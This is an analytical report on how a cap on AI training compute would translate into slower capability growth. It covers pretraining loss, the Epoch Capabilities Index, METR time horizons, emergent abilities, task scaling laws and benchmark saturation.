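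Loss still has some predictive value in this table. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A developer can add capability to a base model through RL, so a model with the same loss may score much higher a year later.

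The best score on the capability index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to RL. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then and stayed so for well over a year, so someone who relied on loss alone would have missed the acceleration.

Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without any fall in loss, using the same 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, using a linear model that explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was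 52 percent as fast (35 to 75 percent).

If the same ratio held at closed laboratories, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would. Companies under such a cap would move staff and chips into RL, which could raise the remaining growth above 52 percent. But RL might yield less and less without better base models.

### Why loss per token does not compare across laboratories

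A model's average loss per token depends on the length of its tokens. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. The first model splits the text into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80, while the second splits it into 320 tokens and has an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 in both cases (250 × 0.80 and 320 × 0.625), so the two models assigned the same probability to the text, even though the second model's average loss is more than a fifth lower.

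Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters removes this distortion, because neither count depends on the tokenizer. Both models then have a loss of 0.2 nats per byte. Researchers often divide this figure by ln 2 to convert it to bits, which gives about 0.29 bits per byte.

Any loss limit shared across companies should correct for differences between tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Without a correction, Anthropic's models would seem much closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that the correction is easy and that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific rule.

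Normalising for the tokenizer doesn't make the published curves comparable, however, because each company tests on its own code. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, and a model may do better on its own developer's code because it has learned the same conventions. A fair comparison would need a shared set of texts that no developer had trained on. Ivanov, for example, used only texts written after the models' training data ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. Until someone does, readers can't compare the heights of the two curves, and can compare their slopes only cautiously, because a one-unit change doesn't mean the same on both scales.

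### The dispute over loss as a limit

The common limits that Pachocki proposes would hold until developers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Perplexity is a useful measure because it tracks general ability without anyone having to guess which skill will appear next. It also reflects progress from better algorithms, which a limit on FLOP alone would not capture.

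Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself names four difficulties: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to specific dangerous abilities, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. They add that a developer could game the measure. In an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet could be extremely capable.

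A developer could also raise its loss in a less obvious way, by lowering the probability that its model gives to one token in 500 from 50 percent to two in a billion. The average loss would rise by about 0.04, as much as OpenAI's loss now falls in three months, and the model might be just as useful for most purposes. Auditors could look for this kind of trick in the training code and data, and could train the model a little further to see whether the loss quickly drops. Honest changes would be harder to judge. For example, if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once, its loss figure would no longer measure quite the same thing.

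Commenters disagree about how serious this problem is. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises a different objection, that we can't tell from the ability to compress text what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software.

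A limit on loss would also let unused research accumulate. Companies could keep finding better training methods without applying them to larger or better base models, and capability could jump if a rival stole those methods or the limit ended. Under a compute cap, a developer could use each improvement immediately, as long as the run stayed within its allowance. Loss would therefore keep falling, and less unused research would accumulate. Unused computing power would accumulate instead if companies kept buying chips.

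Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as incomplete but better than nothing, and they hope to add restrictions on algorithmic research later. They also think existing base models may be good enough for RL to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL, which he considers possibly more dangerous. He would rather combine a capability score measured after RL with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the laboratories. The two OpenAI essays on limits don't mention outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

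### How far loss helps in the conversion

Many of these objections concern the use of loss as a legal or voluntary limit. Converting a compute cap uses loss only as an intermediate estimate, and gaming matters much less because a developer whose compute is capped has no particular reason to make its loss look worse. The unknown floor matters more, because a forecaster needs it to translate a compute multiplier into a change in loss. With a floor of 0.4, a model at 0.76 has 0.36 of reducible loss, and the 0.2 OOM target would lower its loss by about 0.025 in a year if methods stayed the same. With a floor of 0.6, the drop would be about 0.011.

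Loss is most useful when a single laboratory measures it on the same text with the same tokenizer. Kaplan agrees that researchers can use it in that setting to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also helps check estimates of effective compute. If it falls faster than the growth in FLOP can explain, better methods or data are the likely reason. The forecast can serve as a minimum for capability. A future model with o3's loss should be at least roughly as capable as earlier base models with the same loss, and good RL could make it far more capable.

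According to Ivanov's figures, open-weight models gained 13.3 index points a year. Of these, 6.9 came at a fixed loss, so an estimate based only on loss would miss them. That leaves about 6.4 for improvements in loss. If a cap halved the yearly improvement in loss and changed nothing else, index growth would fall to about 10.1 points a year, which is a drop of about a quarter rather than a half. A cap that also covered RL would reduce the 6.9 points gained at a fixed loss too, but estimating by how much requires data on RL compute and capability scores.

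## From training compute to capability scores and task length

Pretraining loss leaves out most of what RL adds, so the conversion also needs a scale that measures finished models. Two such scales, the capability index and METR's time horizon, have long enough records to be useful. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Researchers have estimated how much each scale rises with training compute when methods stay the same, and the estimates roughly agree.

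### How a capability index combines benchmarks

Any one benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale that covers 179 models. Two models can be compared on this scale without having taken the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

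The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 3, GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) would score 23 percent and GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) would score 88 percent.

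Ho and colleagues fitted every capability, difficulty and slope together to 1,324 scores. They found that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The fit didn't assume this, because it used no release dates or compute figures.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. For example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A one-unit gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of answering a WinoGrande question correctly by about 2.7, but that is not very informative for models that already answer nearly all of the questions correctly. It is more informative to compare familiar models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

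The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with a different scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A 23 October list in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) has Fable 5.1 at 166. Small shifts like this are normal because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds results.

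A single score also can't show that a model is better at some subjects than others. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Lee gives Fable 5.1 a higher score of 167. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in older models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on a test that involves images. Still, the index predicts most scores well, explaining an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

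### How METR measures task length

METR starts with people. It times skilled workers on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes:

chance of success = σ(*α* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

The model's 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If *h* is 60 minutes and *α* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. The horizon measures human working time. A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person a working week, though the model may finish them much faster.

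From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. METR estimates it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Estimates this high are imprecise because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge such models.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The two Claude models fit that rule fairly well, since their ECI scores differ by 5 points and their horizons by a factor of 2.5. If the rule still held, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 55 hours, but that extrapolates well beyond the length of most tasks METR has timed.

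### What ten times the compute adds

To isolate the effect of compute, researchers compare models that a developer trained at different sizes with the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's open Llama models, fitting a line to each:

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Across the three families, *k* averages 0.168, though it varies considerably between them. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points, a pattern researchers call log-linear returns. At this rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

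More recent data suggest a somewhat higher return. Epoch AI published ECI scores in September 2026 that include eleven models from these three families. Fitting a straight line to each family's scores gives an average gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about 150 times the compute. The scores of the smallest models are uncertain by almost ten points in either direction, so the difference between 9 and 11 may be noise.

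Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the return for task length. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark results. With the logarithm of the horizon plotted against the logarithm of compute, the slope is about 0.454:

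horizon ∝ compute^0.454

Ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

The index gives a second estimate of the same quantity. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that turns their capability score into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The formula explains 85 percent of the variation in log horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explain a median of 62 percent. Combined with *k* = 0.168, the formula implies that the horizon grows as compute^0.62 (3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62), so ten times the compute gives 4.2 times the task length.

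| Method | Exponent on compute | Task length after a tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Index and formula, average of three Llama families | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Index and rule of 5 ECI points per doubling | 0.55 | 3.6 times |
| Direct fit to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.454 | 2.8 times |
| Index and formula, Llama 3.1 only | 0.44 | 2.8 times |

The last row suggests that the gap between 4.2 and 2.8 comes mostly from the choice of models. For Llama 3.1 alone, *k* is 0.12, which makes the index give almost the same answer as the direct fit. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that low value but found no strong reason to exclude it. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely on benchmark results and on some of the same models.

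The formula may also inflate the higher estimates. It describes models from different years, and the newer ones had more training on long tasks. If that training lengthened their horizons more than it raised their index scores, the formula overstates the effect of compute alone.

### How straight the lines are

Log-linear returns are a good approximation over the tested range, but returns seem to weaken at the top of it. In the September 2026 data, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama 3.1 score by 10.1 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 3.5. The gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 10.8 points to 4.6.

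Part of the bend arises because Meta trained every size on the same text, which left the smallest model extremely overtrained and the largest close to the Chinchilla ratio. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore added compute and also improved the balance between parameters and text. Meta used 8.75 times as much compute for this step, but by the Chinchilla formula, a developer who kept the balance fixed would need about 20 times as much for the same reduction in loss. After this correction, the two gains are 7.8 and 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the bend is smaller but still present.

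Whitfill and colleagues made the same correction to their data. A single slope for all the models explained 91 percent of the variation in log horizon within each group of results before the correction and 95 percent after it. A slope that declines as compute grows explained 97 percent. They call the evidence for such a decline weak because it comes from only two model families. Whether returns decline matters for a cap because the largest Llama 3.1 model used about a fourteenth of Grok 4's compute. If returns keep falling at larger scales, both 0.168 and 0.454 overstate what the next tenfold increase would bring, and therefore what a cap would prevent.

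### Why comparisons across years give a steeper slope

A simpler method is to plot every well-known model's task length against its training compute. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, did this in 2025 with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope was 0.694, so ten times the compute corresponds to tasks about five times as long.

The title says "kind of" because, as the post acknowledges, developers improved their methods over the same years in which they increased compute, so the apparent effect of compute in the plot includes the effect of better methods. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen2 72B with about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, but Qwen2 72B can handle much longer tasks.

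To see how large this effect can be, suppose that the true exponent is 0.454, compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods triple the effective compute from each operation every year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the horizon grows by a factor of 15^0.454 ≈ 3.4. Someone who plotted the horizon against actual compute would see it grow 3.4-fold for each fivefold increase, a slope of 0.76 on log scales. They would conclude that ten times the compute makes tasks 5.8 times as long, when the true figure in this example is 2.8.

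With only GPT models, the post's slope drops to 0.509, which means ten times the compute goes with 3.2 times the task length. That is close to the estimates from single families, but it is based on four models and still includes the effect of several years of better methods.

Using the 0.694 slope to forecast the effect of a cap would exaggerate the loss from slower compute growth. Adding a separate allowance for algorithmic progress would then count that progress twice. The single-family slopes avoid both problems because they describe what happens when compute changes but methods stay the same.

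These slopes are also limited because none of the Llama or Qwen 2.5 models is a reasoning model. In the forum post's data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason at length, do better than the GPT trend predicts for their compute. One commenter on the post expected the old slopes to change once RL used as much computing time as pretraining. For a cap that covers RL, the most useful measurement would come from a family of reasoning models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of pretraining and RL compute.

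### Linear on one scale, exponential on the other

The capability index rises roughly linearly over time, while the time horizon keeps doubling. The table below shows that the two measures largely describe the same progress. The horizons in its last column are predictions made by applying the formula of Ho and colleagues to their index scores, not METR's measurements.

| Model | Ho index | ECI, September 2026 | Predicted horizon |
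|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 134 | 15 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 143 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 | 3 hours |

Each step adds 7 or 8 ECI points and multiplies the horizon by three or four. This is because METR's curve has the same form as the index's, with ln *h* in place of capability and ln *t* in place of difficulty. The index is therefore close to a logarithm of the horizon, which METR reports directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's values before analyzing them so that their trend is approximately linear.

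The index rises with the logarithm of training compute, and the horizon rises with compute raised to a power well below 1. The horizon grows exponentially over time because developers have increased compute exponentially and improved their methods. Under a cap with a constant annual multiplier, such as the 0.2 OOM target, the index would still rise linearly and the horizon exponentially, but the index would rise more slowly and the horizon would take longer to double.

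### Whether the units mean anything

If the same progress can look linear or exponential, it isn't clear what it means for a cap to "halve capability growth". The phrase makes sense only if equal distances on the scale stand for equal amounts of capability, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

The distances between models on the index depend on the S-shaped curve its designers chose. Suppose three models score 50, 80 and 94 percent on a benchmark. The usual curve makes the two gaps between them almost equal. A straight line makes the second gap half the size of the first, and a curve that approaches 0 and 100 percent more slowly can make it nearly three times the size of the first. All three versions rank the models in the same order. Results from many overlapping benchmarks limit how much this choice can distort a long trend, but they can't show which curve is correct. The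 method also assumes that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and slope.

The set of benchmarks also changes over time, as researchers write new ones to separate the best current models. Many recent ones test mathematics and programming. If the new tests are more sensitive to the skills that developers are improving, steady progress can look like a speed-up. Epoch AI found a speed-up that came with reasoning models on the ECI, on METR's log horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. It did not find one on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during RL, so their agreement doesn't establish that general capability sped up.

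Minutes are a well-defined unit, but they may not measure ability well. METR's estimates imply that going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to the time horizon, more than all the AI research that led up to Opus 4.5. Few people would say that a single upgrade increased ability by that much. People may need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them, in which case the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we mean by ability. No experiment can settle which measure is right, because "general capability" has no definition outside the tests.

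High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Defenders of the index concede part of this. Epoch AI says that a score means nothing by itself, but that the scale is linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on it. It doesn't claim that other things people care about, such as economic value, rise in proportion to the score. Ho and colleagues suggest describing differences through models that people have used. A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who has worked with both models has some idea of how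 large that gap is. The method is weaker for future models, because nobody has used one that far beyond today's best.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by expressing a cap's effect as a delay. Suppose developers reach a given model's level in June 2029 instead of June 2028 because of a cap. The delay is a year on the ECI, on METR's scale and on any other scale that ranks models in the same order. "Half as much progress", however, depends on the scale. If a cap halved the annual gain on the ECI, METR's time horizon would still grow exponentially, but after five years it could be many times shorter than without the cap.

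## Jumps, thresholds and saturation on individual benchmarks

A capability index rises fairly steadily because it combines many tests. A score on a single benchmark usually stays near the minimum for a while, climbs quickly, then levels off near the maximum. The same cap can therefore seem to slow progress a lot or not at all, depending on where the model's score is in that range.

### The same compute at the bottom, middle and top of a test

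The S-shaped curve behind the index shows how this happens. In the model families that Ho and colleagues studied, doubling compute adds about 0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 units of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.42 wherever the model starts. The effect on the percentage score varies much more:

| Starting score | After one doubling of compute | After a year under the 0.2 OOM target | After a year of fivefold growth |
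|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| 98% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.1% |

If methods don't change, a year under the target leaves a model's score about 13 points lower than it would otherwise be when the score is near the middle of the test's range, 2 points lower near the bottom, and less than 1 point lower near the top. The loss in general capability is the same in all three cases.

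Small tests make gains on the flat parts of the curve even harder to detect. Starting from 50 percent, a test needs about 54 questions for the uncapped yearly gain to be at least twice its standard error, and about 600 for the capped gain. Starting from 2 percent, the capped gain would take about 7,000 questions. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) drops a reasoning test called COPA because it has only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 4.8 points.

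A low score also gives little idea of how much more compute a model needs to reach the steep part of the curve. If a model scores 2 percent on two benchmarks with slopes of 3 and 6, reaching 50 percent would take about 2,300 times the compute on the first and 48 times on the second. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fits overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the floor on them.

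### Tasks with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks can also make steady progress look like a jump. If all *k* steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*^*k*.

| Success on one step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
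| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90 to 95 percent triples its success rate on a 20-step task, from about 12 to 36 percent. It also halves the failure rate per step, which roughly doubles the length of tasks the model completes half the time, from 6.6 steps to 13.5. If task length in steps grows with compute as Whitfill and colleagues found for task length in minutes, this improvement takes about 4.6 times the compute. With unchanged methods, developers would reach that level of compute in about 11 months at fivefold annual growth and in 3.3 years under the 0.2 OOM target.

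The steps in real tasks aren't independent. If a model succeeds on every step of half its tasks and on 80 percent of the steps in the other half, its average success rate per step is still 90 percent, but it completes 51 percent of 20-step tasks instead of the 12 percent the formula gives. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will also do better than predicted.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

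In 2022, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic problems right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply.

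The most instructive example is Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM then did better than guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the design change they had proposed. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted no benefit from that fivefold increase in compute.

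Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules produced the jumps. A five-digit sum counts as correct only if all five digits are right, so accuracy is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. When they scored the same GPT-3 answers by how many digits were wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities.

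Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of these tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, in part because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. In 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the critique did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a more detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted test scores against pretraining loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. That figure applies only to the text and tokenizer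 they used. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the model was getting better at the task.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in much smaller models too. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one.

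Whether a jump was predictable matters more for estimating a cap's effect than whether it was sharp. A program that almost runs may be useless, so a pass-or-fail score can be the right measure of its value. A forecaster can still predict a jump in that score if a finer measure is improving steadily and can be reliably converted into the final score.

### Predicting task scores through loss

That conversion is difficult even for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and a wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model is better at predicting the correct answer, but it chooses the wrong one.

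*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked compute for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the measure compared the correct answer with the other options, and it was lower still for accuracy. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore predictability. A smoother measure can therefore remove an apparent jump without making individual questions easy to forecast.

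Forecasts for whole benchmarks work better because many of these fluctuations average out. Researchers usually predict a model's loss on the correct answers from its size and training data, using a formula like Chinchilla's, and then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method by training 16 small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and using them to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1 percent of the compute used for the larger ones. The average errors across eight tests were 3.8 and 4.2 points. On four of the tests, including MMLU, both predictions were within 2 points. Errors were larger on tests where scores fluctuated a lot late in training.

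The format of the questions can create a threshold. Bhagia and colleagues compared how well the model predicted the text of each possible answer, which works even for small models. A model that has to reply with a letter such as A or B needs several billion parameters to do better than guessing, so their small models would have been useless for forecasting that version of the test.

### Predicting task scores directly from compute

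A newer method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose this formula:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^*β*

*C* is training compute, and *A* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. *Q* is accuracy after correcting for guessing, so that random answers score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The formula assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. If compute grows by a factor of *m*, the new score follows from the old one:

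new *Q* = *Q*^(*m*^−*β*)

On a test with four options, a raw score of 62.5 percent corresponds to *Q* = 0.5. With an illustrative *β* of 0.2, one year under the 0.2 OOM target raises *Q* to 0.53 and the raw score to about 65 percent. A year of fivefold growth instead raises the raw score to about 70 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times as large. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method by 4.4 and 4.7 points. The team thinks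 errors in the first stage grow in the second.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. The two results are hard to compare because the one-step formulas may have differed and Bhagia's forecasts extrapolated much further in compute. The larger models in that study used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small model, so the direct formula's success over a factor of 6.7 doesn't show that it would work over factors that large.

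Forecasting across a 6.7-fold increase in compute is still useful under a growth cap, because that increase would take about four years at the target of 0.2 OOM a year, compared with 14 months at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A cap would therefore make forecasts easier in this respect if the formula holds for frontier models. That is uncertain, since Grok 4 used more than 12,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the Apple study.

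Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because these made the fits unreliable. Their formula describes how scores on a benchmark improve once they have risen above chance, but can't predict when that rise will begin. It also depends on the training data. Models they trained only on a general web dataset stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every compute budget they tried. Since they tested models before any RL, the results don't show how scores would scale in finished products.

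### Tests without a predictable trend

Many tests don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 percent. Among the others, some scores fell as models improved, some rose and then fell, some jumped suddenly, and some showed only noise or no trend.

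The other 61 percent may still be forecastable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so an S-shaped rise counted as irregular. Some irregularities came from the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another, which used a different number of answer options. One study found no trend on BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

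Poorly tuned small models can hide trends too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters. They couldn't reliably find the scaling law for loss when they tried 16 settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation, and that better scoring rules reduce irregular task results but don't eliminate them.

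The effect of compute also varies by subject. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the best scores (the 98th percentile) that developers typically reach after further training, given a model's pretraining compute. Among open models, the relationship between compute and these scores in one period predicted the next period's scores well on four of six benchmarks. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising over time.

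Scores also rose more in mathematics than in broad knowledge among models of the same size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on the mathematics problems rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in the data, while the estimated best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 15 to 52 percent. Newer models of a given size are often trained on much more text, so this comparison doesn't hold compute constant. Together with the fixed-compute result, though, it suggests that a compute cap would hold back broad knowledge more than mathematics.

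### When a benchmark is saturated

At the top of the curve, a benchmark stops distinguishing between good models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. It uses the term stagnation when those scores are indistinguishable but well below any plausible ceiling, in which case a new kind of model may score higher. The ceiling may be below 100 percent, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

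A study of 60 language benchmarks found saturation in 29, more often in older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate. The count depends on how the study treats uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions, which treats a 400-question test like one with 20. If the best model scores 95 percent on that test and the fifth-best scores 92, saturation is about 0.86 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. It would be 0.05 if all 400 questions were counted. This choice affects the benchmarks' saturation scores much more than their ranking.

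On a saturated test, capped and uncapped models would get almost the same score. A government that relied on such a test could wrongly conclude that its cap had no effect on AI progress. It could make the same mistake with a test that is still too hard for every model.

### Which scores can be forecast

Forecasts from a permitted compute multiplier are most reliable when models of several sizes, trained with the same methods, already score at least 5 points above chance and clearly below the ceiling. The multiplier should also stay within the range where someone has tested the forecasting method.

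| Type of test | Can the multiplier predict the score? | What the estimator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large test with scores between floor and ceiling | Yes, with average errors of about 2 to 4 points in published checks | Fit the direct formula or the two-stage method |
| All-or-nothing task with many steps | Only if someone has measured success on each step | Forecast the success rate per step, then convert it |
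| Test where scores rise quickly at fixed compute | Only for unchanged methods | Estimate algorithmic progress separately |
| Small or erratic test | Usually not | Combine it with similar tests |
| Test where every model is at chance | No | Look for a finer measure, or give a wide range of dates |
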